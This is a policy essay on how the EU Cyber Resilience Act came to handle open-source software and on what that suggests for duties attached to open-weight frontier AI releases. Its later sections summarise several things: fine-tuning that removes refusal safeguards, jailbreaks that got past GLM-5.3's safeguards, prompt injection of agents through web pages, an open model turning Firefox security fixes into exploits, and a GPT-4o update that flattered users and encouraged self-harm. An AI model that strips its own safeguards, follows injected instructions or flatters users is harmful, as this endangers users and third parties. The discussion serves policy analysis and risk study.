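# What EU software security law can teach about duties for open-weight AI releases

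## Background: EU product law, open-source software and open-weight models

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a European Union regulation that sets cybersecurity duties for hardware and software products sold in the EU. The EU adopted it in October 2024, and most of its duties will apply from December 2027. Many of the products it covers contain free and open-source software (software whose makers share the source code under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it). Lawmakers therefore had to decide what duties to place on people who give software away. After a dispute with open-source developers over the first draft, they exempted noncommercial work, placed light duties on "stewards" (organisations that sustain open-source projects without selling them) and kept the full set of duties for those who sell products.

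AI developers now give away models too, by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) single out a small group of these models whose capabilities in risky domains approach or match those of the strongest existing models. The CRA shows one way to divide duties among the people who write, maintain, publish and sell free and open-source software. Whether the same division would suit AI models depends partly on the mechanics of EU product law, which long predates both the CRA and open-weight models.

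### How EU product law works

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods can move freely between member states. According to *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French open-source consultancy inno3, the CRA, the EU AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive are all based on this power. They are mainly laws about the circulation of products, and most of their duties begin when someone supplies a product to others. A programmer who writes code and keeps it private has no duties under the CRA.

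The legal term for that starting point is "placing on the market". Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), it means the first time anyone makes a product available on the EU market. Making a product available means supplying it, as part of a commercial activity, for others to use or distribute, even if nobody pays for it. For example, a company that gives away an app to earn money from other services through it is still supplying the app commercially.

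Older EU rules on toys, machinery and drones use the same vocabulary. The European Commission explains it in a handbook called the Blue Guide, which ICAEW (2022), a professional body for accountants, describes as not legally binding but key to interpreting the rules. Under the Blue Guide's wording, reprinted in *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* by the trade association EDANA, supply requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right, but not a physical handover, so a download can qualify. The concept also applies to each individual product, not to a product type. According to the European Commission's guidance on energy-efficient products, an individual item can enter the market only once and must meet the requirements in force on that date. Two identical washing machines can therefore face different rules if the maker supplies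 one before a new law applies and the other afterwards.

Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. Under the CRA, this is a person or organisation that develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name or trademark, "whether for payment, monetisation or free of charge". A retailer that orders cameras from a factory and sells them under its own brand is the manufacturer of those cameras. Importers and distributors have narrower duties.

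Under the CRA, a manufacturer must first assess the product's cybersecurity risks in both its intended and foreseeable uses, and design the product accordingly. It then writes technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment to show that the product meets the legal requirements. The manufacturer can do this assessment itself for most products, but stricter procedures apply to certain higher-risk categories, such as smart door locks and baby monitors. Once the product has passed, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

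The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complies with the EU rules that apply to it, not a public authority's seal of approval. Member states may not then obstruct the product's sale on grounds that the CRA covers. After the sale, the manufacturer must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If it learns that the product does not meet the requirements, it must correct the fault, or withdraw or recall the product.

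All of this assumes a single identifiable firm that decides on the product's design, controls what ships, earns money from it and remains reachable for years. Most makers of physical goods fit that description reasonably well.

### How people make open-source software

In an open-source project, contributors, who may be strangers to one another, propose changes to the code. One or more maintainers review the proposals, decide which to accept and publish new versions. Larger projects often have a foundation, a legal entity that may host the code, manage money and help steer development. Companies build the software into products, and some pay their own staff to work on the project.

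Software developers fetch components largely automatically from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and Maven Central (for Java). The Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), written by a group of organisations that run such infrastructure, says that every modern application depends on these registries. A company can thus ship a product with many components whose authors it has never contacted and who may not know that the company exists.

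Many maintainers object when companies treat them as part of a supply chain. The best-known statement of this complaint is *I am not a supplier* (2022), by the developer Thomas Depierre. A volunteer who posts code online has neither the contract nor the pay that a supplier gets. "We do not have a business relationship with all these organisations," Depierre wrote, in a passage reprinted by the developer news site Changelog. Common open-source licences reflect this by putting the risk of using the code on the user. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Open Source Security, Depierre discussed the distance between the companies that use open-source software and the hobbyists who produce much of it.

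David A. Wheeler of the Linux Foundation gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg received an email demanding a formal, detailed response about Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a different piece of software called Log4j. The sender was not a customer and had paid nothing.

Each participant in such a project matches only part of the CRA's definition of a manufacturer. A contributor develops software but does not market it. A maintainer controls what goes into a release, but may have no business, no budget for a conformity assessment and no contract with any user. A foundation can let a project use its name and servers without employing its developers. The company that sells a product containing the component earns the revenue, but may have had no say in the component's design. inno3 describes the role of manufacturer in open source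 as "fundamentally distributed, often voluntary", and sees this as the source of friction with laws meant to trace a faulty product back to its maker.

Depierre's account fits hobby projects best, but plenty of open-source software does not come from hobbyists. An engineer at Google or Meta may maintain a project on paid time, which gives the employer technical influence and helps it recruit. Other companies write most of an open-source program themselves, brand it and make money from it. Such a company is clearly the manufacturer, and the European Commission states that a manufacturer who places open-source software on the market has the ordinary obligations.

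### What an open-weight release contains

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of them so that the model produces better outputs. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes weights as a numerical parameter space, derived from data, that maps inputs to outputs. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and reading them reveals very little about what the model can do, so developers have to test it to find out.

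Companies that keep their weights private usually offer hosted access. The user sends a request over the internet, the model runs on servers the company controls, and only the answer comes back. The company can therefore refuse customers, watch for abuse and replace a model that turns out to be unsafe.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights as files and users run the model on their own machines or on rented ones. Definitions vary a little. Tse and colleagues require only that the parameters be publicly available for download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also requires the developer to supply the tokenizer (the component that splits text into units the model can process), a full account of the model's architecture and enough code to run it, all of which a user needs in practice.

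People often call such models "open source", but most are released without the materials an outsider would need to rebuild them. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the term "fully open source AI" for releases that include the training data, training code and documentation as well as the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a current example, a Swiss model. Its developers released the weights and the training and evaluation code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and every dataset they used is public. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, has set a standard for AI that falls between releasing only the weights and fully open source. It requires "sufficiently detailed" information about the training data but not the data itself, a concession that remains contested.

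These distinctions matter legally because exemptions for open source depend on what a developer has shared and on what terms. The CRA's definition of free and open-source software, for example, is based on source code. A file of weights has no source code in the ordinary sense. Its nearest equivalents are the training code and data, which most open-weight developers withhold.

Open-weight models also differ from most open-source software in that a frontier model normally comes from one organisation, which gathered the data, paid for the training run and put its name on the result. The maker is therefore rarely hard to identify, but it has limited control over the model after publication. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise notes that developers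 cannot recall a model once they have released it. Recall, one of the last resorts of EU product law, is therefore largely unavailable for downloaded weights.

### Fine-tuning

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. This changes the weights, and therefore the model's behaviour, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building. Others fine-tune a model to improve its performance in a language that large companies neglect, or to adapt it to a specialised profession.

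Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. A model's refusals of dangerous requests usually come from earlier training and are stored in its weights, so further training can undo them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that this takes little expertise or money. Tse and colleagues are more cautious about making that claim for the largest models, which need substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune. The two views are compatible if the expertise and money required depend on the model's size. Size offers limited protection, though, because one capable group can publish a modified version for everyone else to download. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, even when the user trains on harmless data.

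Open-weight models are awkward for product law because the model in use may not be the one the developer assessed. A software company can study the version it shipped, but an open-weight developer has to consider versions that other people will make, for purposes it may never hear about.

### Three EU laws and their dates

Two EU laws besides the CRA are relevant to free releases of software and AI. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 rules on compensating people harmed by defective products. Liability is strict, so an injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. According to the Directive's preamble, software is a product however it is delivered, and courts should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

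The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and sets separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must assess and reduce large-scale dangers. A provider must also notify the European Commission once it knows that it is developing such a model, so this duty can apply before the model is supplied. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also request that a provider withdraw or recall a model, though for open weights this could stop further official downloads without retrieving existing copies.

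The dates below come from the texts of the CRA and the Directive, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*. They reflect the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act. A May 2026 correction to the Directive set its cut-off at 8 December, but older summaries often give 9 December.

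| Date | Law | What applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act | Entry into force |
| 10 December 2024 | CRA | Entry into force |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act | Definitions and first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 11 June 2026 | CRA | Rules on notifying the bodies that carry out outside conformity assessments |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models; transparency rules |
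| 11 September 2026 | CRA | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| After 8 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | Liability for products placed on the market or put into service after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI systems in listed areas of use |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA | All remaining duties, including those on product design and the CE mark |
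| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate |

All three laws make some allowance for open source, but the conditions differ, so the same developer can be exempt under one law and bound by another. According to inno3's summary, the allowance depends on commercial activity in the CRA, on the licence and what the developer has published in the AI Act, and on whether the supply is free of charge and outside commerce in the Directive. The Directive's article on scope mentions only commercial activity; inno3 takes the condition about price from the preamble.

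Lawmakers also designed the existing exemptions mainly with software in mind. An open-weight release can involve the company that trained the model, the platform that hosts the files, third parties who fine-tune the model and businesses that build products on the result. This raises the question of which of them should have duties when a developer gives away a capable model, and what those duties should be.

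## How the Cyber Resilience Act came to treat open source separately, 2022 to 2024

The European Commission's September 2022 proposal for the CRA dealt with open source in one paragraph of the preamble. Over the next fifteen months, that paragraph became one of the most disputed parts of the law, and negotiators replaced it with the current division between exempt developers, stewards and manufacturers.

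### The problem the Commission wanted to solve

By 2021 cybercrime cost the world an estimated €5.5 trillion a year, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The Commission blamed widespread vulnerabilities in products, irregular security updates, and buyers' lack of information about which products were safer. Its examples included WannaCry, a worm that used a flaw in Windows to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017, and an attack through Kaseya's network administration software that hit more than 1,000 companies and forced a supermarket chain to close all 500 of its shops in Sweden.

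Both attacks went through software that companies sold. The case for regulating free components rests more on Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which is a free component that records what a program does. Many companies had built Log4j into their products, and attackers used the flaw against thousands of organisations. Hermansen (2025), in *Unaware and Uncertain*, presents Log4Shell as part of the reason governments began to set security standards for software. It cannot have been the origin of the CRA, though, because Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the law in September 2021 and Log4Shell became public that December. At most it strengthened the case for covering components as well as finished devices.

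In March 2022, the Commission had not yet decided how far the law should reach, and it asked the public for evidence on several options. One was to regulate devices and the software inside them, and to leave stand-alone software for later. The security researchers Ludvigsen and Nagaraja (2022) opposed this in *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)*. They argued that the distinction made no sense, because an unmaintained device in a hospital can give attackers a way into every other system there. The Commission chose the widest option, which covered all software. Respondents to its consultation rated that option 4.08 out of 5 for effectiveness, with consumer organisations at 5.00 and producers at 3.85. This choice brought programs that people download from the internet within reach of the law, so their developers needed an exemption to stay outside it.

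### Recital 10 and the problem of paid support

The Commission put the exemption in recital 10, a numbered paragraph in the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law but create no rules themselves. Recital 10 excluded open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". It listed three signs of commercial activity besides charging for the software itself: charging for technical support, providing a platform through which the manufacturer earns money from other services, and using personal data for most purposes other than improving the software.

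The reference to technical support caused the most immediate alarm, because many projects pay their developers by selling support. The non-profit NLnet Labs, for example, gives its software away and sells support to some of the organisations that use it. Under recital 10, selling support could make its activity commercial. Its free downloads would then count as products on the EU market, and NLnet Labs would owe the full set of a manufacturer's duties for software that most of its users had never paid for. If it failed to meet them, it could be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. NLnet Labs' *Open-source software vs. the proposed Cyber Resilience Act* replaced the word "manufacturers" with "developers" when it explained the duties, to show that they would fall on developers.

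EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned that a project would lose the exemption as soon as it accepted even small donations or earned a little from support. This was a pessimistic reading of the recital, which did not mention donations and said only that charging for support "might" indicate commercial activity. But a small organisation could not know in advance how a regulator would interpret "might".

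### The objections of 2023

The first warnings came in the autumn of 2022 from NLnet Labs and from the Internet Society's *The EU’s Proposed Cyber Resilience Act Will Damage the Open Source Ecosystem* (2022). In January 2023 the think tank OpenForum Europe sent the Commission a letter about recital 10, published as *The CRA and Open Source Software*. The Eclipse Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and three business associations supported the letter. The Open Source Initiative also made its own submission, *What is the Cyber Resilience Act and why it’s dangerous*.

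One objection was that the law would make people liable for products from which they earned nothing. The Python Software Foundation raised this objection in April in *The EU's Proposed CRA Law May Have Unintended Consequences* (2023). The foundation publishes the Python programming language and runs the PyPI registry, from which users downloaded 10 billion packages in an average month. Companies build profitable services with this code and pay the foundation nothing for it. It feared that it could still be financially liable for any product containing Python. It asked lawmakers to "follow the money" and place responsibility on whoever assembles and sells the product.

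Another argument was that open-source developers do not know how others will use their work. Dirk-Willem van Gulik of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of projects, explained in *Save Open Source* in July 2023 that certifying a product means showing that it is secure enough for its intended purpose and setting. A foundation that publishes a component knows neither, and open-source licences do not allow it to restrict who uses the code or for what. For the same reason, van Gulik thought it nearly impossible for such a foundation to promise a product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", as the proposal required.

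Critics also argued that the proposal would put pressure on the wrong people. *Making the Cyber Resilience Act work for open source software developers* (2023), by the code-hosting company GitHub, cited the 2017 breach at Equifax, which exposed sensitive data on nearly 150 million people. Equifax had not installed an available fix for the flaw. GitHub concluded that the law should push companies to apply such fixes promptly. It also worried that distributors' duties might apply to its own platform and to the package repositories that programmers rely on, including that of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system.

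The most drastic warning was that software would become unavailable in Europe. The Python Software Foundation wrote that the potential costs would make it "impossible in practice" to keep offering Python and PyPI to the European public. Van Gulik recalled that US export controls on cryptography in the 1990s had driven much of that industry to Europe, and thought that open-source communities might split over the CRA. In *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, Ruohonen and Timmers (2024) suggested that the threat of blocked downloads might have been merely part of "an aggressive lobbying strategy". Lawmakers changed the text before anyone had to act on the threat, so it remains unclear how many projects would have left.

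The best-known protest, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2023), was about procedure. Its twelve signatories, which included the Open Source Initiative and Linux Foundation Europe but not Apache or Debian, complained that the EU was about to regulate more than 70% of the software in Europe "without an in-depth consultation". They asked lawmakers to consult them and offered to send a delegation, but proposed no wording of their own.

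The Commission's draft already required manufacturers to exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable checks, on components they took from others. In *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem* (2023), the software developer Bert Hubert proposed letting manufacturers meet this duty by joining industry groups that would pay for audits and improvements of widely used open-source software. Companies that profit from the code would fund this work, and lawmakers would not have to decide which informal projects were organised enough to regulate.

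Some of these arguments apply better than others to open-weight models. A company that has paid to train a frontier model can hardly claim that it can't afford a compliance department. But it knows about as little as Apache does about what strangers will do with its files.

### Why lawmakers refused a blanket exemption

The fullest account of the lawmakers' reasoning comes from van Gulik, one of their critics. On 7 July 2023, representatives of Apache and of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption project, spoke with EU policymakers. According to van Gulik, the policymakers said they knew how much the software industry depended on open source, and this was why they wanted the law to cover open-source foundations. Open source often makes up 95% or more of the software that a small European company uses or sells, and the company is responsible for all of it.

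The policymakers assumed that compliance would add about 25% to development costs. Suppose a company wrote 5% of the code in its product and costs rise in proportion to the amount of code. Certifying the whole product would cost the company five times its own development budget, because it would pay the 25% surcharge on twenty times as much code as it wrote. If the foundations had already certified their 95%, the company would pay the surcharge only on its own code, or a quarter of that budget.

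Van Gulik replied that a company that builds a product from certified parts still has to show its customers that the whole is secure, and that the makers of the parts cannot do this for it. But the policymakers were right that it is cheaper for someone to examine a component once than for a thousand companies to examine it separately. The disagreement was largely over who should pay. Under the policymakers' plan, foundations would have paid, although they often had less money than the companies they would be helping, whereas Hubert's industry groups would have shared the cost among the companies.

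A blanket exemption would also have covered companies that publish their code and make money from it in other ways. CNLL, an association of more than 300 French open-source firms, pointed out that such firms sell maintenance contracts, and cited this as evidence that the market already provided security support (CNLL, 2023). But it was equally a reason for lawmakers to treat those firms like any other software vendor. If publishing the source code were enough for an exemption, a vendor could escape the CRA by changing its licence.

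### The Parliament and Council versions

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopted its own draft of the law on 19 July 2023. In Parliament, the industry committee approved a text by Nicola Danti, an Italian liberal, with 61 votes in favour, 1 against and 10 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council ready to start interinstitutional negotiations*.

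Danti's text met several of the objections. In the version the European Parliament (2023) published, individual contributors had no duties, and merely hosting open-source software did not count as supplying it. Charging for support was no longer a sign of commercial activity if the price only covered costs. But the committee also wanted regulators to look at how a project developed its software, which provoked new protests.

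A project was probably noncommercial if no single company controlled what went into the code, but commercial if one organisation developed the software and earned revenue from related business. It was also "generally" commercial if its main contributors worked for companies and either the contributors or their employers could control changes to the code. Recurring donations from companies also counted as commercial.

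GitHub's *No cyber resilience without open source sustainability* (2023) warned that projects might ban contributors from companies and that companies might forbid their staff to contribute. GitHub and CNLL both somewhat overstated the rule, which applied only where company employees were a project's main contributors. GitHub described it as covering any project in which a corporate employee had the right to change the code, and CNLL described it as covering any project with company employees among its contributors. Van Gulik pointed out more precisely that the rule covered control by developers as well as by their employers, so an airline pilot who wrote code at weekends could make a project commercial because an airline is a commercial entity. Van Gulik proposed counting only control by the company, but the committee did not adopt the change.

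Parliament's test would be easier to apply to a frontier open-weight model than to most of the projects it was meant for. Much of the difficulty with the test came from shared control over code, and a frontier model normally has a single maker.

Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of Parliament, favoured a different approach. His amendment, recorded in Parltrack's *48 Amendments of Bart GROOTHUIS related to 2022/0272(COD)*, would have treated an activity as commercial only if someone charged for the use of a product to make a profit beyond technical support. That would have settled the position of NLnet Labs, but it might also have exempted a large company that gave software away to attract customers to a paid platform. The committee kept platforms on its list.

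The Council, which represents the national governments, took a simpler approach. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023) started from the general rule that the CRA covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and then described what might count as one. GitHub preferred this version, and van Gulik thought it "a bit better" than Parliament's. Hubert was less satisfied, having searched for a clear EU definition of commercial activity and found none. The Commission's Blue Guide suggests that occasional supplies by a non-profit may fall outside the term, but it leaves unclear whether the same applies to a non-profit that publishes a new version every month.

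By then, drafts that included the idea of an open-source steward were also circulating. As Hubert described the early versions, a steward had to govern or support collaboratively developed software, but the drafts defined collaborative development as development that nobody controlled. Hubert's one-person project would not have qualified, but it might have if a friend had joined. Under these drafts, stewards would not have faced fines, but they would have had a long list of security tasks.

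### The deal of 30 November 2023

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 30 November 2023, and the text appeared on 20 December. The main change was to separate developing software from supplying it. The Python Software Foundation's *EU's Cyber Resilience Act Passes with Wins for Open Source* (2024) quotes a passage under which supplying open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer does not monetise it. Regulators therefore no longer had to ask who employed the contributors.

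The table compares Parliament's position with the agreed text. The details of the agreed text come from the Python Software Foundation, Ruohonen and Timmers, extracts in Kyle Mitchell's *Free and Open in the Latest Draft* (2024), and Hubert's *EU CRA: What does it mean for open source?* (2023).

| Objection | Parliament, July 2023 | Agreed text, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Charging for support makes a project commercial | Exempt if the price only covers costs | Same |
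| Accepting donations makes a project commercial | Recurring donations from companies count as commercial | Donations do not count if the project has no intention of making a profit |
| Employing contributors makes a project commercial | Generally yes, if they are the main contributors and they or their employers control the code | The test depends on monetisation by the manufacturer |
| Foundations would have a manufacturer's duties | No general exemption for non-profits | Non-profits are exempt if all earnings after costs go to non-profit aims; stewards have light duties |
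| Public repositories would count as distributors | Hosting alone is exempt | Hosting alone is exempt |
| Developers would have to report exploited flaws before fixing them | Manufacturers must give a warning within 24 hours | Same for manufacturers; looser rules for open-source projects and stewards |

The campaigners did not get everything they wanted. GitHub had wanted all paid support to fall outside the law, but support sold at a profit can still make a supplier commercial. The ban on shipping products with known exploitable vulnerabilities stayed, although it applies only to those with a manufacturer's duties. Hubert's industry groups did not become a formal way to comply, and the law does not oblige manufacturers to fund the projects they use. But manufacturers must report flaws in a component to its maintainers, and the Commission may set up voluntary programmes to attest the security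 of open-source software. Ruohonen and Timmers think many lobbyists overlooked the value of these two measures, though Hubert had drawn attention to both.

Much also depended on words the law left vague. Ruohonen and Timmers note that its definitions article does not define monetisation, regular contributions or financial assistance. In ITPro's *"Ill-informed" EU lawmakers risk blurring the definition of open source*, Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, criticised lawmakers for writing their own definition of open source, which covers software whose source code is "openly shared", instead of using the established one. She feared that this might exclude code that a company develops in private and publishes later. Her reading seems strained, because the wording does not say when the sharing must begin, but if she is right, it would matter a good deal to AI developers, who nearly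 always train their models in private.

Most of the campaigners welcomed the result. The Python Software Foundation considered it a win, although it noted that the steward was a "brand new idea in European law" and that it would have to watch how regulators applied the concept. According to the Council of the European Union's copy of the text, the negotiators also promised guidance on what the law means for open-source developers, which left some of the uncertainty to a later document.

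### Who was consulted, and what changed minds

Before proposing the Act, the Commission received 176 replies to its public consultation and held workshops with about 100 representatives from all member states. It listed manufacturers, trade associations, consumer groups, academics and security professionals among those it had consulted, but no open-source foundations. CNLL says the Commission did not consult the open-source sector beforehand. The foundations could have replied, since the consultation was open to anyone, but many had never dealt with EU product law, and the signatories of the April letter admitted they had no established relationship with the lawmakers.

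Contact after the proposal was poor too, by CNLL's account. In December 2022 the Commission invited many experts to workshops on open source in Brussels, but the CRA was not on the agenda and the officials responsible for it did not take part. A European association of open-source businesses arranged a meeting with the Commission early in 2023, but the meeting was postponed twice, the second time indefinitely. In May, at an online briefing for small companies, Commission staff told participants that open source was not an appropriate subject there and that they had nothing to worry about. This is one side's version, but Apache's experience was similar. Van Gulik described the conversation of 7 July as Apache's first meaningful contact with the lawmakers, and the committee voted twelve days later.

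The campaigners also acted late. The Python Software Foundation published its statement on 11 April 2023 and the open letter followed on 17 April, when Parliament was considering amendments only until 26 April. In June, Parliament's consumer committee voted for amendments that would have protected open-source projects, but the subject turned out to be outside its remit. By July, critics were responding to a leaked text that the main parties had already roughly agreed on.

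The negotiators met in private, so it is hard to know what changed their minds. Danti said the deal had "addressed the concerns of the open source community", as quoted in ITPro's *Reprieve for open source industry as agreement reached on Cyber Resilience Act*. The Python Software Foundation gives much of the credit to OpenForum Europe, which gathered many groups' objections and presented them to legislators together. Alden (2025), in *Open source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, credits advocacy by Eclipse, the Open Source Initiative, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla and others. Ruohonen and Timmers also think the lobbying may have worked, because the original proposal was stricter.

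In January 2023 GitHub asked the Commission to replace "commercial activity" with "paid or monetised product". The final law kept the Commission's term but made monetisation central to its meaning. Van Gulik had complained that the CRA treated open-source foundations either as full manufacturers or as nothing at all, and had suggested that they could reasonably accept the parts about handling vulnerabilities. The steward regime roughly matches that suggestion. Lawmakers still wanted to place some duties on foundations, but they accepted much lighter ones once critics had shown which of the original duties a foundation could perform.

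## How an open-weight frontier model differs from flawed software

The dispute over the CRA was about who should fix flaws in free software and who should pay for the work. Lawmakers were worried about products that attackers could break into. With an open-weight frontier model, the main worry is that the model works well and a user uses it to harm other people, in which case the developer may have nothing to fix.

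### Flaws and capabilities

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, and the organisations that ran the software wanted it fixed. No legitimate user lost anything when the fix arrived. Openness helped because anyone could read the source code, look for the faulty lines and propose a correction.

Suppose instead that a model can find unknown flaws in other people's software and write working code to exploit them. A security team can use this ability to find holes in its own systems, and a criminal can use it to break into a hospital that has never downloaded the model and has no contract with its developer. The criminal has no reason to install an update that makes the model less useful for crime. If the developer removed the ability altogether, the security team would lose it too. An ability that serves legitimate work but can also cause serious harm is called a dual-use capability. Skill at troubleshooting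 biology experiments is another example.

Ordinary software can also be dual-use. Security professionals have long shared free tools for testing network defences, and criminals use the same tools. The CRA would require a company that sells such a tool to make the tool itself secure, but it has no general rule against selling tools that customers might use to harm others. A frontier model differs largely in degree, because it can supply some of the skill that a conventional tool requires of its operator.

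Models also have ordinary flaws. A model that reads web pages and runs commands for its user may obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a page. This harms the user, who would gladly switch to a version that ignores such instructions. Access to the weights helps outsiders test the model for flaws like this and study what goes wrong, much as access to source code does for software.

A failed refusal is harder to classify. Getting around a model's refusal of a dangerous request resembles exploiting a software vulnerability, except that the attacker is also the user. The company behind a hosted model can still fix the weakness, but if the model runs on the attacker's own machine, the fix reaches only people who choose to install it.

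The two dangers can also make each other worse. In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI reported, in a study listed on its *Open-weight models* page, that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in source code but had not yet delivered them to users. The model produced attacks on six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled attackers could always work out a flaw by studying its fix, but the model made this cheap. Publishing source code still helped to repair Firefox, but the release of a capable model made the period before users received the update more dangerous.

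### Why a developer cannot take a release back

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the control over misuse that hosted access gives, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Four months later it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. If someone found a similar problem in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop distributing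 it and publish a better version, but could not change or withdraw the copies people already have.

Nobody can recall published source code or published model weights. But a company that fails to install a software fix, as Equifax did, endangers itself and its customers, so it has good reason to install the fix once it understands the problem. When a model has a dangerous capability, the copies that matter most belong to people who want to keep them.

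As Casper and colleagues point out, an open-weight model often passes through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. This makes it hard to study who uses a model and for what, and to decide who is accountable when it causes harm. People along the way can also insert harmful behaviour that later users do not know about.

The decision to publish therefore matters much more than the decision to ship a software product. Some developers have recognised this. Z.ai said publicly that GLM-5.3 had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that selected security partners could use the model first, in controlled environments. This kind of staged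 release postpones publication of the weights, but publication is still irreversible once it happens.

### How well safeguards survive further training

Developers can protect a hosted model with filters that screen what users send and what the model returns. Anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can leave those filters out, so the only safeguards that might last are those in the weights.

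The most common safeguard is refusal training, which fine-tuning can undo. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI staff produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that a very small amount of further training could compromise a model's safety training at trivial cost (summarised in Santana Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removing them more laborious. Thousands of text models whose makers set out to disable the safeguards have already been shared publicly.

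Santana Gomes uses the same evidence to argue that open weights are the wrong target. Qi and colleagues found the weakness in a closed model too, because its provider let customers fine-tune it over the internet. This is a fair point about fine-tuning services, but their providers can inspect what customers train the model to do and close their accounts, while an open-weight developer can do neither.

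Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more durable approach because it leaves attackers less to recover. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, removing material on an entire field of science gave longer-lasting protection, but removing material related to simple tendencies, such as toxic language, or to narrow scientific topics did not. One team's filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

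OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving some of the data is mild filtering, so this result is only weak evidence against more thorough attempts. The prospects are less clear for cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list whether filtering can separate the two as an unresolved question.

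Several of the strongest open models of 2026 had weak safeguards to begin with. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this comparison. But AISI, which sells no models, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier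 open models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare. If a closed model shows a new ability to attack software, its developer can let trusted organisations use the model to repair their systems before an open model of similar ability appears.

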